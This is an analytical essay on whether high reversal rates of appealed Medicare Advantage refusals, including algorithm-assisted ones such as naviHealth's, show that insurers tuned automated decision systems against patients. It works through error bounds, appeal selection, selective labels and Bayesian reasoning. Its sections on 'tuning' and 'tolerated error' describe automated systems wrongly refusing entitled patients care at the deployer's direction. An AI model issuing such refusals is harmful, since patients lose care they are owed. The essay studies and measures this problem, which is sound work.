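# Appeal reversal rates as evidence that deployers tuned automated decisions against users

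## Automated refusals, appeals and the possible meanings of a reversal

Health insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms use automated systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, whether a person gets care, money or an account. People who are refused can usually appeal, and in some settings most of those who appeal win. Patients and families suing the insurer UnitedHealth have argued that the company kept using a system it knew to be wrong, citing a high rate of successful appeals. Whether such a rate can support that conclusion depends on how each refusal came about, which refusals people appealed, and who reversed them.

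In June 2024, 19 US health insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals of admission to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed only 18% of the refusals. Both figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The inspectors concluded that insurers had at first refused some patients care they medically needed, and expressed concern about the refusals that nobody appealed. The high reversal rate may mean that most of the unappealed refusals were wrong too. Or people may have appealed only the refusals they were sure of overturning, or insurers may have reversed refusals for reasons that had little to do with who was right. The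 95% figure is consistent with all three explanations, and it covers every appealed refusal, whatever part software played in it.

### Who decides, and where a deployer can act

The 19 insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They require prior authorization for many kinds of care, which means a doctor or hospital must get the insurer's approval before the care begins. The health research organisation KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99% of members need such approval for some services, mostly costly ones. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum per member, however much care the member uses. The advocacy group Medicare Rights Center reports in *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled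 Nursing Care* that inspectors worry this arrangement rewards insurers for refusing care. Every insurer in the programme has this motive, so we can't tell from the motive which of them acted on it.

An automated refusal involves several parties. The developer builds the system. The deployer uses it and sets its thresholds, targets and instructions, but may not have built any of it. The user is the person the system makes a decision about, such as a patient, claimant or account holder, and may never touch the software. A reviewer often looks at the system's output before a refusal is sent. In health insurance, this is a nurse or doctor.

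One company can fill more than one of these roles. The contractor naviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group but works for many insurers, and it handled half of the nursing-facility requests that the inspectors counted. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide both admission and length of stay. When UnitedHealth's own plans use it, the developer and deployer belong to the same corporate group. Another insurer that hires naviHealth is also a deployer, even if it has never looked at the settings. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an insurer remains responsible for anyone it delegates decisions to, and must employ a physician who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of those decisions.

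A deployer can influence a system's decisions at several points. In a hypothetical case, software scores each request from 0 to 100 for the patient's need for nursing care and recommends approval at 60 or above. If managers raise the threshold to 70, refusals increase immediately, even though the model is as accurate as before. Managers can also leave out an input, such as whether the patient lives alone. Or they can choose a model that its developer trained on patients whose insurers had cut their stays short. Such a model will tend to predict short stays.

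Other settings lie outside the software. A deployer can tell reviewers to follow the recommendation unless a supervisor approves an exception. It can judge reviewers by how closely patients' actual stays match the predicted ones, or assign them so many files that each file gets only a couple of minutes. Reviewers working under these conditions have little chance of catching a wrong recommendation and some reason not to look for one.

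None of this has to appear in an insurer's written medical criteria. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that UnitedHealth's latest review of its medical policies found minor problems in how the company develops them. The review did not examine how the company applies them, which is where thresholds, targets and reviewers' time matter.

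### Appeal rate, reversal rate and wrongful refusal rate

At the June 2024 percentages, patients and doctors would appeal 180 of every 1,000 refusals, an appeal rate of 18%. The insurer would change 171 of those 180 wholly or partly in the patient's favour. The reversal rate counts only appealed refusals, so it would be 95%.

The wrongful refusal rate is the share of all 1,000 refusals that the governing rules did not allow. It cannot be calculated from the appeal rate and the reversal rate. Someone would have to re-examine every refusal, including the 820 that drew no appeal. Suppose an auditor does so and finds 120 wrongful refusals among the 171 reversals and another 180 among the 820, for a total of 300 and a wrongful refusal rate of 30%. These audit figures are invented. Quite different ones would fit the same 18% appeal rate and 95% reversal rate because of selection, meaning that appealed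 cases may differ from the rest in ways that bear on whether the refusal was correct.

In the example, 51 refusals were reversed on appeal although the rules had allowed them. The usual explanation is that paperwork was missing from the original request. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reported that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, responded to the inspectors' report by saying that doctors' offices often send in on appeal what they had left out earlier. AHIP also complained that the inspectors had not separated administrative refusals from medical ones. KFF also accepts that missing documents may explain some reversals.

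The objection is partly fair, because a percentage alone doesn't distinguish a missing page from a bad judgement. But AHIP gave no figure for such cases, although its member companies have the files needed to count them. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh whom Connole interviewed, proposed requiring insurers to give a reason for each reversal. That would separate refusals that were wrong from the start from those explained by a billing-code error or a change in the patient's condition. People could still reasonably disagree about who was at fault in some cases, such as when an insurer refuses a request over a missing page that a phone call would have produced.

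### Model error, tolerated error and tuning

Suppose, next, that the auditor's 300 wrongful refusals are real. They could have come about in three ways.

*Model error* is a wrong decision that nobody chose. For example, a software update at a hypothetical insurer makes its system drop the second page of scanned hospital notes. The system then refuses coverage to patients whose need for nursing appears only on that page, and no one at the company knows about the fault.

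*Tolerated error* is error that favours the deployer, and that the deployer did not design but kept after learning of it. At the same insurer, a clerk who handles appeals notices that the reversed cases all have a second page, and tells her managers. The repair would take two weeks. The managers see that the refusals save money and that few patients appeal, and they postpone the repair until next year.

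*Tuning* means setting a system's threshold, target, inputs or instructions so that it decides in the deployer's favor more often than the governing rules allow. At another insurer, the scanner works perfectly, but managers raise the score required for approval from 60 to 75, knowing that Medicare's rules entitle most patients who score in between to coverage.

The governing rules matter because every threshold turns away some people who qualify and lets through some who don't, and a strict one isn't wrong in itself. KFF explains that since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers' prior authorization requirements may not make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Without an outside standard like this, tuning would be hard to tell from ordinary cost control.

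Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what it should. The misalignment is deployer-induced when the system fails its users because of what the deployer asked of it. Tuning plainly fits this definition. Tolerated error fits only a broader one, because the managers with the broken scanner never asked for errors and only declined to ask for improvements.

Model error also becomes tolerated error once someone with the power to fix it finds out, even if the software has not changed. An insurer that reverses 95% of its appealed refusals could have known the number of reversals, because it issued them, even if it never looked into the cause. A deployer that avoids looking is hard to classify, because it has not learned of the error in the ordinary sense but is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

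All three can produce the same reversal rate, but they call for different responses. People who blame a company for an unforeseen scanner fault usually mean that it should have tested more carefully. Delaying the repair because the errors save money is worse, and raising the threshold knowing that it will turn away entitled patients is worse still, because there the refusals are the purpose. Engineers can fix the scanner, but if they retrain the model at the company that raised its threshold, managers can set the new one just as strictly. A penalty, an outside check on the settings, or a way of paying insurers that takes the profit out of refusing might change that company's conduct. For tolerated error, a modest rule requiring companies to investigate by a deadline when reversals pass a certain level could help a good deal.

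The inspectors' report identifies both error and money as possible causes of refusals. HHS OIG asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to act on breakdowns in insurers' first reviews, and questioned whether contractors get enough training and oversight. Fixing these problems would address error. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the inspectors also found that for-profit plans refused nursing-facility care more often than non-profit ones, and suggested that money may partly drive the higher rates. If so, better training will not lower them much.

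### The appeal routes in Medicare Advantage

How much a reversal reveals about the refusal also depends on who decided the appeal. Medicare's guide, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, lists five levels of appeal. Patients whose insurer stops paying partway through a stay have a separate, faster route.

| Step | Who decides | How a case gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The insurer that refused | The patient, a representative or the doctor asks within 65 days of the notice |
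| Independent review | An outside reviewer that CMS retains | Automatically, if the insurer upholds any part of its refusal or misses its deadline |
| Hearing | Usually an administrative law judge | The patient asks within 60 days, with at least $200 at stake in 2026 |
| Appeals Council | The Medicare Appeals Council | The patient asks within 60 days |
| Federal court | A district court | The patient asks within 60 days, with at least $1,960 at stake in 2026 |
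| Fast appeal, when a stay is cut short | A quality improvement organisation | The patient asks by noon on the day after the notice arrives |

At reconsideration, the insurer has 30 days to decide about care that has not begun, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. Doctors can add evidence at this stage, including papers that were missing earlier. Cases the insurer does not concede go to an independent review entity, which has its own doctors and other health professionals to judge medical need, according to HHS. C2C Innovative Solutions replaced Maximus as CMS's contractor for this work on 1 May 2026, according to the agency's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. The entity's reversal rates from before and after that date will therefore come from different reviewers.

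The 95% consists of insurers' own reversals, which may happen for several reasons. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), KFF points to one that has little to do with the patient's condition. Losing before the independent reviewer lowers a plan's star rating, the government's public score of its quality. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore refuse freely and reverse itself whenever someone appeals, so that weak refusals never reach the reviewer. KFF offers this as a possibility and names no insurer that does it. An insurer with no such strategy could also prefer to concede doubtful cases, and its figures would look much the same.

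The independent reviewer reverses refusals far less often than insurers do. Janet Sutton's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments* (Commonwealth Fund, 2024) reports that the independent reviewer overturned 3% of the 165,000 appeals it received in 2022, down from 7.1% in 2016. Insurers reviewing their own refusals had reversed 75% of them between 2014 and 2016. The 3% rate doesn't mean that insurers are right 97% of the time, because the independent reviewer sees only the cases left after insurers have conceded those they don't care to defend, and almost two-thirds of its work in 2022 concerned things like office visits, dental care and laboratory tests. Sutton suggests that the rate may have fallen because insurers are applying the coverage rules better, but it would also fall if they conceded earlier and more often. A single reversal by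 the independent reviewer is still stronger evidence of a wrong decision than a single concession, because someone with no stake in the refusal has found against an insurer that chose to stand by it.

The fast appeal is for people already in care. In a continued-stay review, an insurer decides during a stay whether to keep paying, and a prediction of how long the patient should need care can directly inform that decision. The patient should get notice at least two days before coverage ends. An appeal filed on time skips the insurer's reconsideration, as CMS explains in *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review*, and goes to a quality improvement organisation, an outside body under contract to Medicare. Patients who missed the deadline previously had to appeal to the insurer. Since January 2025 they too can appeal to the outside body, and so can people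 who have already left care, according to CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*.

The regulation, which FindLaw reprints, puts the burden on the insurer to prove that ending coverage is correct. The insurer must also send the patient a detailed explanation on the day it learns of the appeal, and the reviewer decides by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. A patient who loses can ask the reviewing organisation to look again, and then appeal to a judge. Because the case skips the insurer's reconsideration, the insurer has no chance to concede at that stage, and a reversal is an outside reviewer's judgment that the decision to stop paying was wrong. Occasionally, a reversal may instead reflect the insurer's failure to supply records, since a reviewer who does not receive them may decide on the information available.

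## How much error a reversal rate can reveal

Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that about 0.2% of the people it refuses file appeals, and that 90% of those appeals succeed. The 90% covers only the refusals that patients appealed, so it can't be read as the error rate for all refusals. At these rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180. The other 99,800 could all be correct or all be wrong without changing either percentage.

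The same problem arises in baseball, with lower stakes. In April 2026, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that a new automated system had overturned 54% of the umpires' calls that teams challenged. Teams had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, so the 54% isn't the umpires' error rate across all calls. A team starts each game with two challenges and loses one whenever a challenge fails, so it has reason to save them for calls it feels sure are wrong.

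### The lowest and highest possible error

We write *a* for the appeal rate and *r* for the reversal rate, and assume for now that reviewers reverse every wrongful refusal that reaches them and no others. Then a share *a* × *r* of all refusals were wrongful and reversed, and a share *a* × (1 − *r*) were rightful and upheld. Nobody appealed the remaining share, 1 − *a*, so we don't know how many of those refusals were wrongful.

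If all the unappealed refusals were rightful, the wrongful refusal rate *w* is just *a* × *r*. If all of them were wrongful, it is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*), which simplifies to 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The true rate must lie somewhere between:

*a* × *r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The gap between the floor and the ceiling is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

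The table applies the formula to the lawsuit's figures, KFF's figures for all Medicare Advantage prior authorization in 2024, and HHS OIG's June 2024 figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

| Refusals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Lowest possible wrongful rate | Highest possible wrongful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
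| All prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The lawsuit's 90% reversal rate is higher than the whole programme's 80.7%, but its floor on the error rate is about fifty times lower. Long-term care hospitals and nursing facilities have similar floors, at 13.0% and 17.1%, even though their reversal rates are 36% and 95%. The floors are close because patients appealed twice as large a share of the refusals for long-term care hospitals.

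The upper bounds on error are too high to be of much use, but the lower bound is useful because it doesn't depend on who appeals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) make this point about social media posts in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no data from any platform. They argue that if only people with strong cases appeal, there may be far fewer reversals than wrongful removals, but there cannot be more. In their example, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and restores 47,000 on appeal. It has conceded that at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, so it has missed its target even if all the others were correct.

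A company can run this check without an auditor because it already has both counts. The check can reveal errors, but passing it doesn't show that a company decides well. A company will pass however badly it decides if its patients hardly ever appeal, or if it starts rejecting appeals it used to grant. The reversals counted must also be reversals of the refusals in the denominator. An insurer that counts both by calendar year can get the wrong result if it reverses a December refusal in January. KFF's 80.7% also includes partial reversals, where the insurer may have been wrong about only some of the care.

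### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers sometimes reverse correct refusals. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by subtracting ε, the share of reversals that were not genuine admissions of error, so the floor becomes (1 − ε) × *a* × *r*. Such reversals include those made as goodwill gestures, after changes of policy, or because of evidence that arrived after the first decision. Late evidence matters a great deal in Medicare Advantage.

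In the invented audit described earlier, the rules had allowed 51 of the 171 refusals that the insurer reversed. That makes ε about 30%, and the floor falls from 17.1% to 12%. Suppose a regulator decided that no more than 10% of nursing-facility refusals may be wrongful. The 17.1% floor would show a breach unless ε were above 41%, meaning that the rules had allowed more than 41% of the reversed refusals. To rebut that finding with missing paperwork alone, AHIP would have to show that missing paperwork explains about that share of the reversals.

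If reviewers sometimes uphold wrongful refusals, the ceiling on the error rate rises, and with no limit on how often they do so, it reaches 100%. This hardly matters for nursing facilities, since insurers upheld fewer than 1% of all refusals on appeal. For long-term care hospitals they upheld 23%, so errors among those could raise the ceiling considerably.

Medical testing supplies a way to handle both kinds of mistake together. The economist Jörg Stoye faced a similar problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when health agencies had tested few people and the tests missed some infections. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, cites the standard correction. Translated to appeals, let *s* be the share of wrongful refusals that reviewers reverse once they see them, and *t* the share of rightful refusals that they leave standing. Then:

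wrongful share of appealed refusals = (*r* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

An insurer might reverse every wrongful refusal on appeal, so *s* is 100%, but defend only one in ten rightful ones, so *t* is 10%. It might do this for the sake of its star rating, as KFF suggested. If its reversal rate is 95%, the formula gives 0.05 / 0.10, so half the appealed refusals were wrongful. At an 18% appeal rate, the floor drops to 9% of all refusals. If the insurer instead conceded 95% of appeals regardless of merit, the denominator would be zero and the reversal rate would contain no information about error.

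A low reversal rate can also mislead. If an insurer's first reviewers and its appeal reviewers share the same overly strict reading of Medicare's rules, the appeal reviewers will agree with the first and reverse few decisions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to know whether shared mistakes or over-generous reversals have the larger effect.

### How strongly the appeals are selected

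The floor and ceiling assume nothing about who appeals. We can learn more from a simple model of it, at the price of an assumption. Suppose that people appeal wrongful refusals with probability *p* and rightful ones with probability *q*, and go back to perfect review. Of all refusals, a share *wp* are wrongful and appealed, and a share (1 − *w*)*q* are rightful and appealed. Only the first group wins, so:

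*r* = *wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*)

The equation is easier to use when written as odds: *r* / (1 − *r*) = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × (*p* / *q*). The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a refusal was wrongful, multiplied by the ratio of the appeal rate for wrongful refusals to the appeal rate for correct ones.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) reports that 13% of a random sample of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, and that insurers had earlier reversed about 75% of the refusals that were appealed. Under the model, both figures can be right if wrongly refused people appeal about 20 times as often as rightly refused people. The 20 is the odds of reversal on appeal (75%, or 3 to 1) divided by the odds that a refusal was wrongful (13%, or about 0.15 to 1).

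People could plausibly appeal wrongful refusals 20 times as often as rightful ones. In the same report, insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal. If 13% of the refusals were wrongful, there were 195,000 wrongful refusals, and people successfully appealed 44% of them. For the reversal rate to be 75%, people must also have lost about 28,700 appeals, or 2.2% of the rightful refusals. A doctor who knows the coverage rules might well appeal nearly half of the wrongful refusals and very few of the rightful ones. This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different years and the 75% also covers refusals to pay for care already given. If insurers conceded some cases they could have won, the real ratio was lower than 20.

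The next table shows the wrongful refusal rate that the model gives for several reversal rates, depending on how selective the appeals are.

| Wrongly refused people appeal | 75% reversed | 80.7% reversed | 90% reversed | 95% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often as rightly refused people | 86% | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| Equally often | 75% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 times as often | 38% | 46% | 64% | 79% |
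| 20 times as often | 13% | 17% | 31% | 49% |

A 90% reversal rate means a 90% error rate only in the second row, where people appeal regardless of the merits. The first row would describe a service whose most deserving patients are too ill to appeal.

If we rule out the first row, the wrongful refusal rate can't be higher than the reversal rate. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2020) made the same assumption about infections in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. Doctors mostly tested people with symptoms, so untested people were presumably no more likely to have the virus than tested people. Even so, Manski and Molinari could place the infection rate in Illinois only between 0.1% and 51.7%, because the state had tested about 0.5% of its people. If review is perfect, the same assumption narrows the range for long-term care hospitals from 13–77% to 13–36%. For nursing facilities,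 it lowers the upper bound only from 99.1% to 95%. The assumption helps least where the reversal rate is highest, which is where people most want to draw conclusions.

To estimate the infection rate, Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were false. Stoye objected that this kept their upper limit on the infection rate at 40% or above, whatever the tests found. Similarly, if a study of appeals assumed that 10% to 40% of upheld refusals were wrongful, its upper limit on the share of wrongful refusals would be at least 40%, whatever the reversal rate. Stoye preferred to put limits on how accurate the tests were and how strongly testing favoured the infected, which are closer to things that researchers can study separately.

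### Which disputes people contest

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, is the best-known work on what trials can tell us about disputes that never reach trial. It predicts that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, however favourable the law is to them. If the same held for appeals, a reversal rate of 50% would be normal, and 95% would look alarming.

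*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model with accident cases, ordered along a line by how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Neither side knows exactly where their case lies, so each estimates its position with some random error. They go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of a plaintiff win exceeds the defendant's by more than the extra cost of a trial, as a share of the damages. Otherwise they settle.

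Disagreements of that size arise mostly in close cases. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal line, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff's own estimate falls two standard deviations short of the line, the same difference gives chances of 2.2% and 0.1%, which are so close that the case settles. So trials consist mainly of cases near the line, with roughly as many on one side as on the other.

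The 50% result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must have the same amount at stake, predict trial outcomes very accurately, and settle whenever a deal would leave both better off. Steven Shavell replied in 1996 that any rate of plaintiff victory is possible if one side knows more than the other. Gelbach (2016) found that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model also allows any rate.

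The evidence supports the general idea much better than it supports the 50% figure. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts read malpractice files, including those of settled cases. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and the others 23%. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century English prosecutions. For a while, judges sent cases to a jury even after the parties had settled, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled, compared with 37% in those that had. Selection was strong in both studies, but it favoured weak claims in the first and strong claims in the second.

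Joel Waldfogel found that win rates were close to 50% where only about a tenth of cases reached trial, and far from 50% where trials were common. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), Siegelman and Waldfogel estimated trial rates and win rates together, and their model fitted four of the six types of case they studied. Most studies that simply check whether plaintiffs win half their trials find that they don't.

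Medicare appeals also break the assumptions because an insurer's concession at reconsideration counts as a reversal, whereas a settled lawsuit drops out of the trial statistics. The first stage of a Medicare appeal therefore resembles a settlement more than a trial, and Priest and Klein's theory gives no reason to expect a 50% reversal rate there. The independent reviewer is a closer match to a court, but its reversal rate in 2022 was 3%, far below 50%. Models in which one side is better informed can explain such a low rate. In one of them, defendants who know they are likely to lose accept the settlement on offer, so the plaintiff wins a smaller share of the cases that remain.

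Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's further claim that selection is too strong for anyone to infer anything about the law or the quality of cases from win rates. They cite a study of job discrimination suits in which plaintiffs won less often during recessions, when workers who couldn't find new jobs were probably bringing weaker cases. So a change or difference in reversal rates can be informative even though no particular rate is normal.

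HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. These rates correspond to odds of 0.16 and 6.1, which differ by a factor of about 38. Under the selection model, if both insurers wrongly refused care at the same rate, the second insurer's patients would have had to be about 38 times as selective about what they appealed. That is hard to believe for the same kind of care in the same month. Differences in how readily insurers concede appeals could still explain much of the gap, and an insurer with only a few appeals can easily have an extreme reversal rate. The inspectors asked CMS to find out the reasons.

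### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers ran into the problem when they tried to test whether software decides better than people. In bail cases, for example, we learn whether a defendant would miss his court date only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave the problem its name. The "labels" are the known outcomes, and earlier decisions select which cases have one.

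Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that he ran into this problem as a student while advising a company that made small loans. He could easily check the software when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. When the software would have lent but the officers had refused, there was no repayment to check. Without further assumptions, the uncertainty about the software is proportional to the number of these unchecked cases, just as the gap between floor and ceiling equals the share of refusals that nobody appealed.

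Whether a refusal was wrongful usually becomes known only when someone appeals. An insurer or regulator that tests the insurer's system only on appealed cases could therefore get a badly distorted picture of it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, and that official assessments of a system may be wrong as a result.

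Selective labels is a missing-data problem and doesn't explain why people appeal. It is compatible with a reversal rate of 5% or 95%, so we can't use it to determine what rate is normal. Research on the problem is more useful for its methods for estimating the missing data.

### What narrows the range

The simplest way to narrow the range is to have more appeals. At an appeal rate of 18% the range is 82 points wide, and at 80% it would be 20 points wide. Hospitals probably differ in how readily their staff appeal, so a researcher could start with the hospital that appeals most. That hospital's range would describe other hospitals only if insurers wrongly refused patients there at about the same rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies a related idea, which is to fill in missing outcomes using differences between decision-makers. The paper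 gives conditions for calculating the error exactly, describes them as too strong for most purposes, and derives a range for cases where they fail.

Random assignment can serve the same purpose as hospitals' habits, and more reliably. Suppose a regulator takes 1,000 people whom insurers have refused nursing care and randomly picks 500 to receive an advocate who will file an appeal for them. Among those without an advocate, 18% appeal and 95% of them win, as before. Among those with one, 70% appeal and half of them win. All these figures are invented except the 18% and 95%. If the appeal reviewers make no mistakes, between 35% and 65% of the refusals in the group with advocates were wrong. Because the groups were chosen at random, the same range applies to the group without advocates, apart from chance differences between the two.

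The experiment would also show how selective ordinary appeals are. Advocates raised appeals by 52 percentage points and successful appeals by about 18, so roughly a third of the additional appeals succeeded, compared with 95% of those that people filed on their own. The people who would not have appealed without an advocate had weaker cases on average, but many of them were right. But a skilled advocate might win some cases by finding a missing form or by persisting until the insurer gave in. Those reversals would not be evidence of wrongful refusals, so the regulator would have to subtract them, as with ε.

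The most direct remedy is to have independent doctors judge a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the invented audit from earlier, 180 of the 820 unappealed refusals were wrongful, or 22%. If the insurer had many thousands of refusals in the same proportions and doctors read 400 randomly chosen unappealed files, they would typically find a figure within about four points of 22%. Combined with the reversals that an auditor had confirmed as wrongful refusals, which made up 12% of all refusals, this could put the overall wrongful refusal rate between about 27% and 33%, narrowing the range from 82 points to about seven.

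A random sample of decisions doesn't depend on who appeals, but reviewers still have to judge each file correctly. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which checked the quality of a random 5–10% of its draft decisions, with no appreciable effect on how often cases were later sent back. Doctors who audit an insurer's refusals will likewise miss its errors if they use the insurer's criteria instead of Medicare's.

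## What would distinguish deliberate tuning from model error

Suppose an audit establishes that 30% of an insurer's refusals were wrongful. We still wouldn't know whether anyone at the company had chosen them. A high reversal rate is evidence of tuning only to the extent that insurers that tune their systems are more likely to have one than insurers that don't. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

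odds of tuning after seeing the rate = odds before × (chance of the rate under tuning ÷ chance of the rate otherwise)

Suppose we initially believe that one insurer in five tunes its system, which makes the odds 1 to 4. We then learn that a particular insurer reverses more than 90% of appealed refusals. If 60% of insurers that tune have a rate that high, and 50% of the others do too, the rate is 1.2 times as likely for an insurer that tunes. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises the probability that this insurer tuned its system from 20% to about 23%. The figures are invented, but they show that a high rate is weak evidence of tuning if it is also common among insurers that don't tune.

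Reversals could be common among appealed decisions because of model error, late documents, concessions to avoid outside review, or appeal reviewers who read the rules more generously than the first reviewers did. Many cases may also be borderline, so that two careful reviewers often disagree, but that alone would produce a reversal rate closer to 50% than to 95%.

### What a wrongful refusal is worth

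An insurer receives a request worth *V* that the rules require it to pay. If it refuses, the patient appeals with probability *a*, and an appeal succeeds with probability *r*. The insurer ends up paying only if both happen, so on average it keeps *V*(1 − *ar*). Each appeal costs it *c* to handle. Its expected gain is therefore:

gain from refusing = *V*(1 − *ar*) − *ac*

KFF cites an average payment of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in traditional Medicare in 2023. At the June 2024 rates, 18% of denials are appealed and 95% of those appeals succeed, so 82.9% of denials stand. If handling an appeal costs $500, which is a guess, appeals cost an average of $90 per denial. The insurer's expected gain from each denial is then $16,000 × 0.829 − $90, or about $13,200.

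The reversal rate hardly affects this result. If the insurer lost every appeal instead of 95% of them, it would gain only $144 less per refusal. The appeal rate matters far more. If 36% of patients appealed, the gain would be about $10,300, and if all of them did, it would be $300. Wrongly refused patients probably appeal at a higher rate than 18%. If 44% of them appealed, the rate estimated earlier from 2018 figures, and every appeal succeeded, the insurer would still gain about $8,700.

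The formula leaves out several costs. A patient refused a nursing facility may need home care that the insurer also covers, or may return to hospital. If home care costs $3,000 per refusal on average and extra hospital stays cost $1,500, the $13,200 falls to about $8,700. Lost star ratings, fines and lawsuits would reduce it further, but they depend on the insurer's whole record and are hard to assign to one refusal. The formula also leaves out delay, which could raise the figure. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed care by five to six days on average, and a patient who recovers somewhat while waiting may need a shorter stay.

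The calculation is the same whether managers designed the wrongful refusals or discovered an error and tolerated it. A company that finds a fault causing 1,000 wrongful nursing-facility refusals a year would give up about $13 million a year by repairing it, before accounting for the omitted costs.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Better evidence would come from facts that we'd expect under tuning and wouldn't expect otherwise. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

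| Explanation | Direction of the errors | What a rise follows | After the deployer learns of the reversals | New evidence in reversed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Mostly refusals | A new threshold, target or contract | Refusals continue | Seldom |
| Model error | Both ways, unless the fault is one-sided | A change in software or data | Refusals fall after a repair | Seldom |
| Tolerated error | Mostly refusals | A change in software or data | Refusals continue | Seldom |
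| Late documents | Mostly refusals | A change in forms or in doctors' offices | Refusals continue until the paperwork improves | Usually |
| Borderline cases | Both ways | More close cases | Refusals continue | Sometimes |
| More generous reviewer | Refusals, by the reviewer's standard | A new reviewer, who raises reversals only | Refusals continue | Seldom |
| Concession | None needed | A bigger penalty for losing outside review, which raises reversals only | Refusals continue | Seldom |

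Ordinary model error is a serious alternative explanation for high reversal rates, because current models make many mistakes on claims without being tuned to. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on insurance claims. They correctly decided whether to pay in 74–80% of cases overall, but in only 65–74% of medical cases. Kimi-K2.6, for example, was right on 87% of car claims and 70% of medical ones. An insurer using such a model would wrongly refuse many claims even with neutral settings.

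A poor model should also issue wrongful approvals. If an auditor found 60 wrongful refusals and 55 wrongful approvals, we'd suspect a poor model. If the auditor found 110 and 5, we'd suspect that something was pushing decisions towards refusal. Appeal records can't reveal this pattern because patients don't appeal approvals, so the auditor has to sample approved requests as well. Even a one-way pattern can be an accident. Nobody planned for the scanner to drop the second page of hospital notes, but the fault produced only refusals.

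Timing can distinguish the scanner from the raised threshold. Suppose an insurer's refusal rate jumps from 8% to 12% in the month when managers raise the score required for approval, while patients' ages, diagnoses and hospital records stay much the same. The refusal rate doesn't change at another plan that uses the same software but kept its old threshold. If half of insurers that tune their decisions would show such a jump, and 5% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability of tuning in the earlier example rises from 23% to 75%. A new contract that pays a contractor more when stays are shorter could produce a similar jump. If the contractor installed new software in the same month, the auditor would have to rerun the old version on the new requests to find out which change caused the jump.

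Refusals that continue long after the insurer has noticed the reversals are hard to blame on a fault it doesn't know about. But their persistence doesn't show whether the insurer tuned the system deliberately or tolerated an error, and some repairs take a year.

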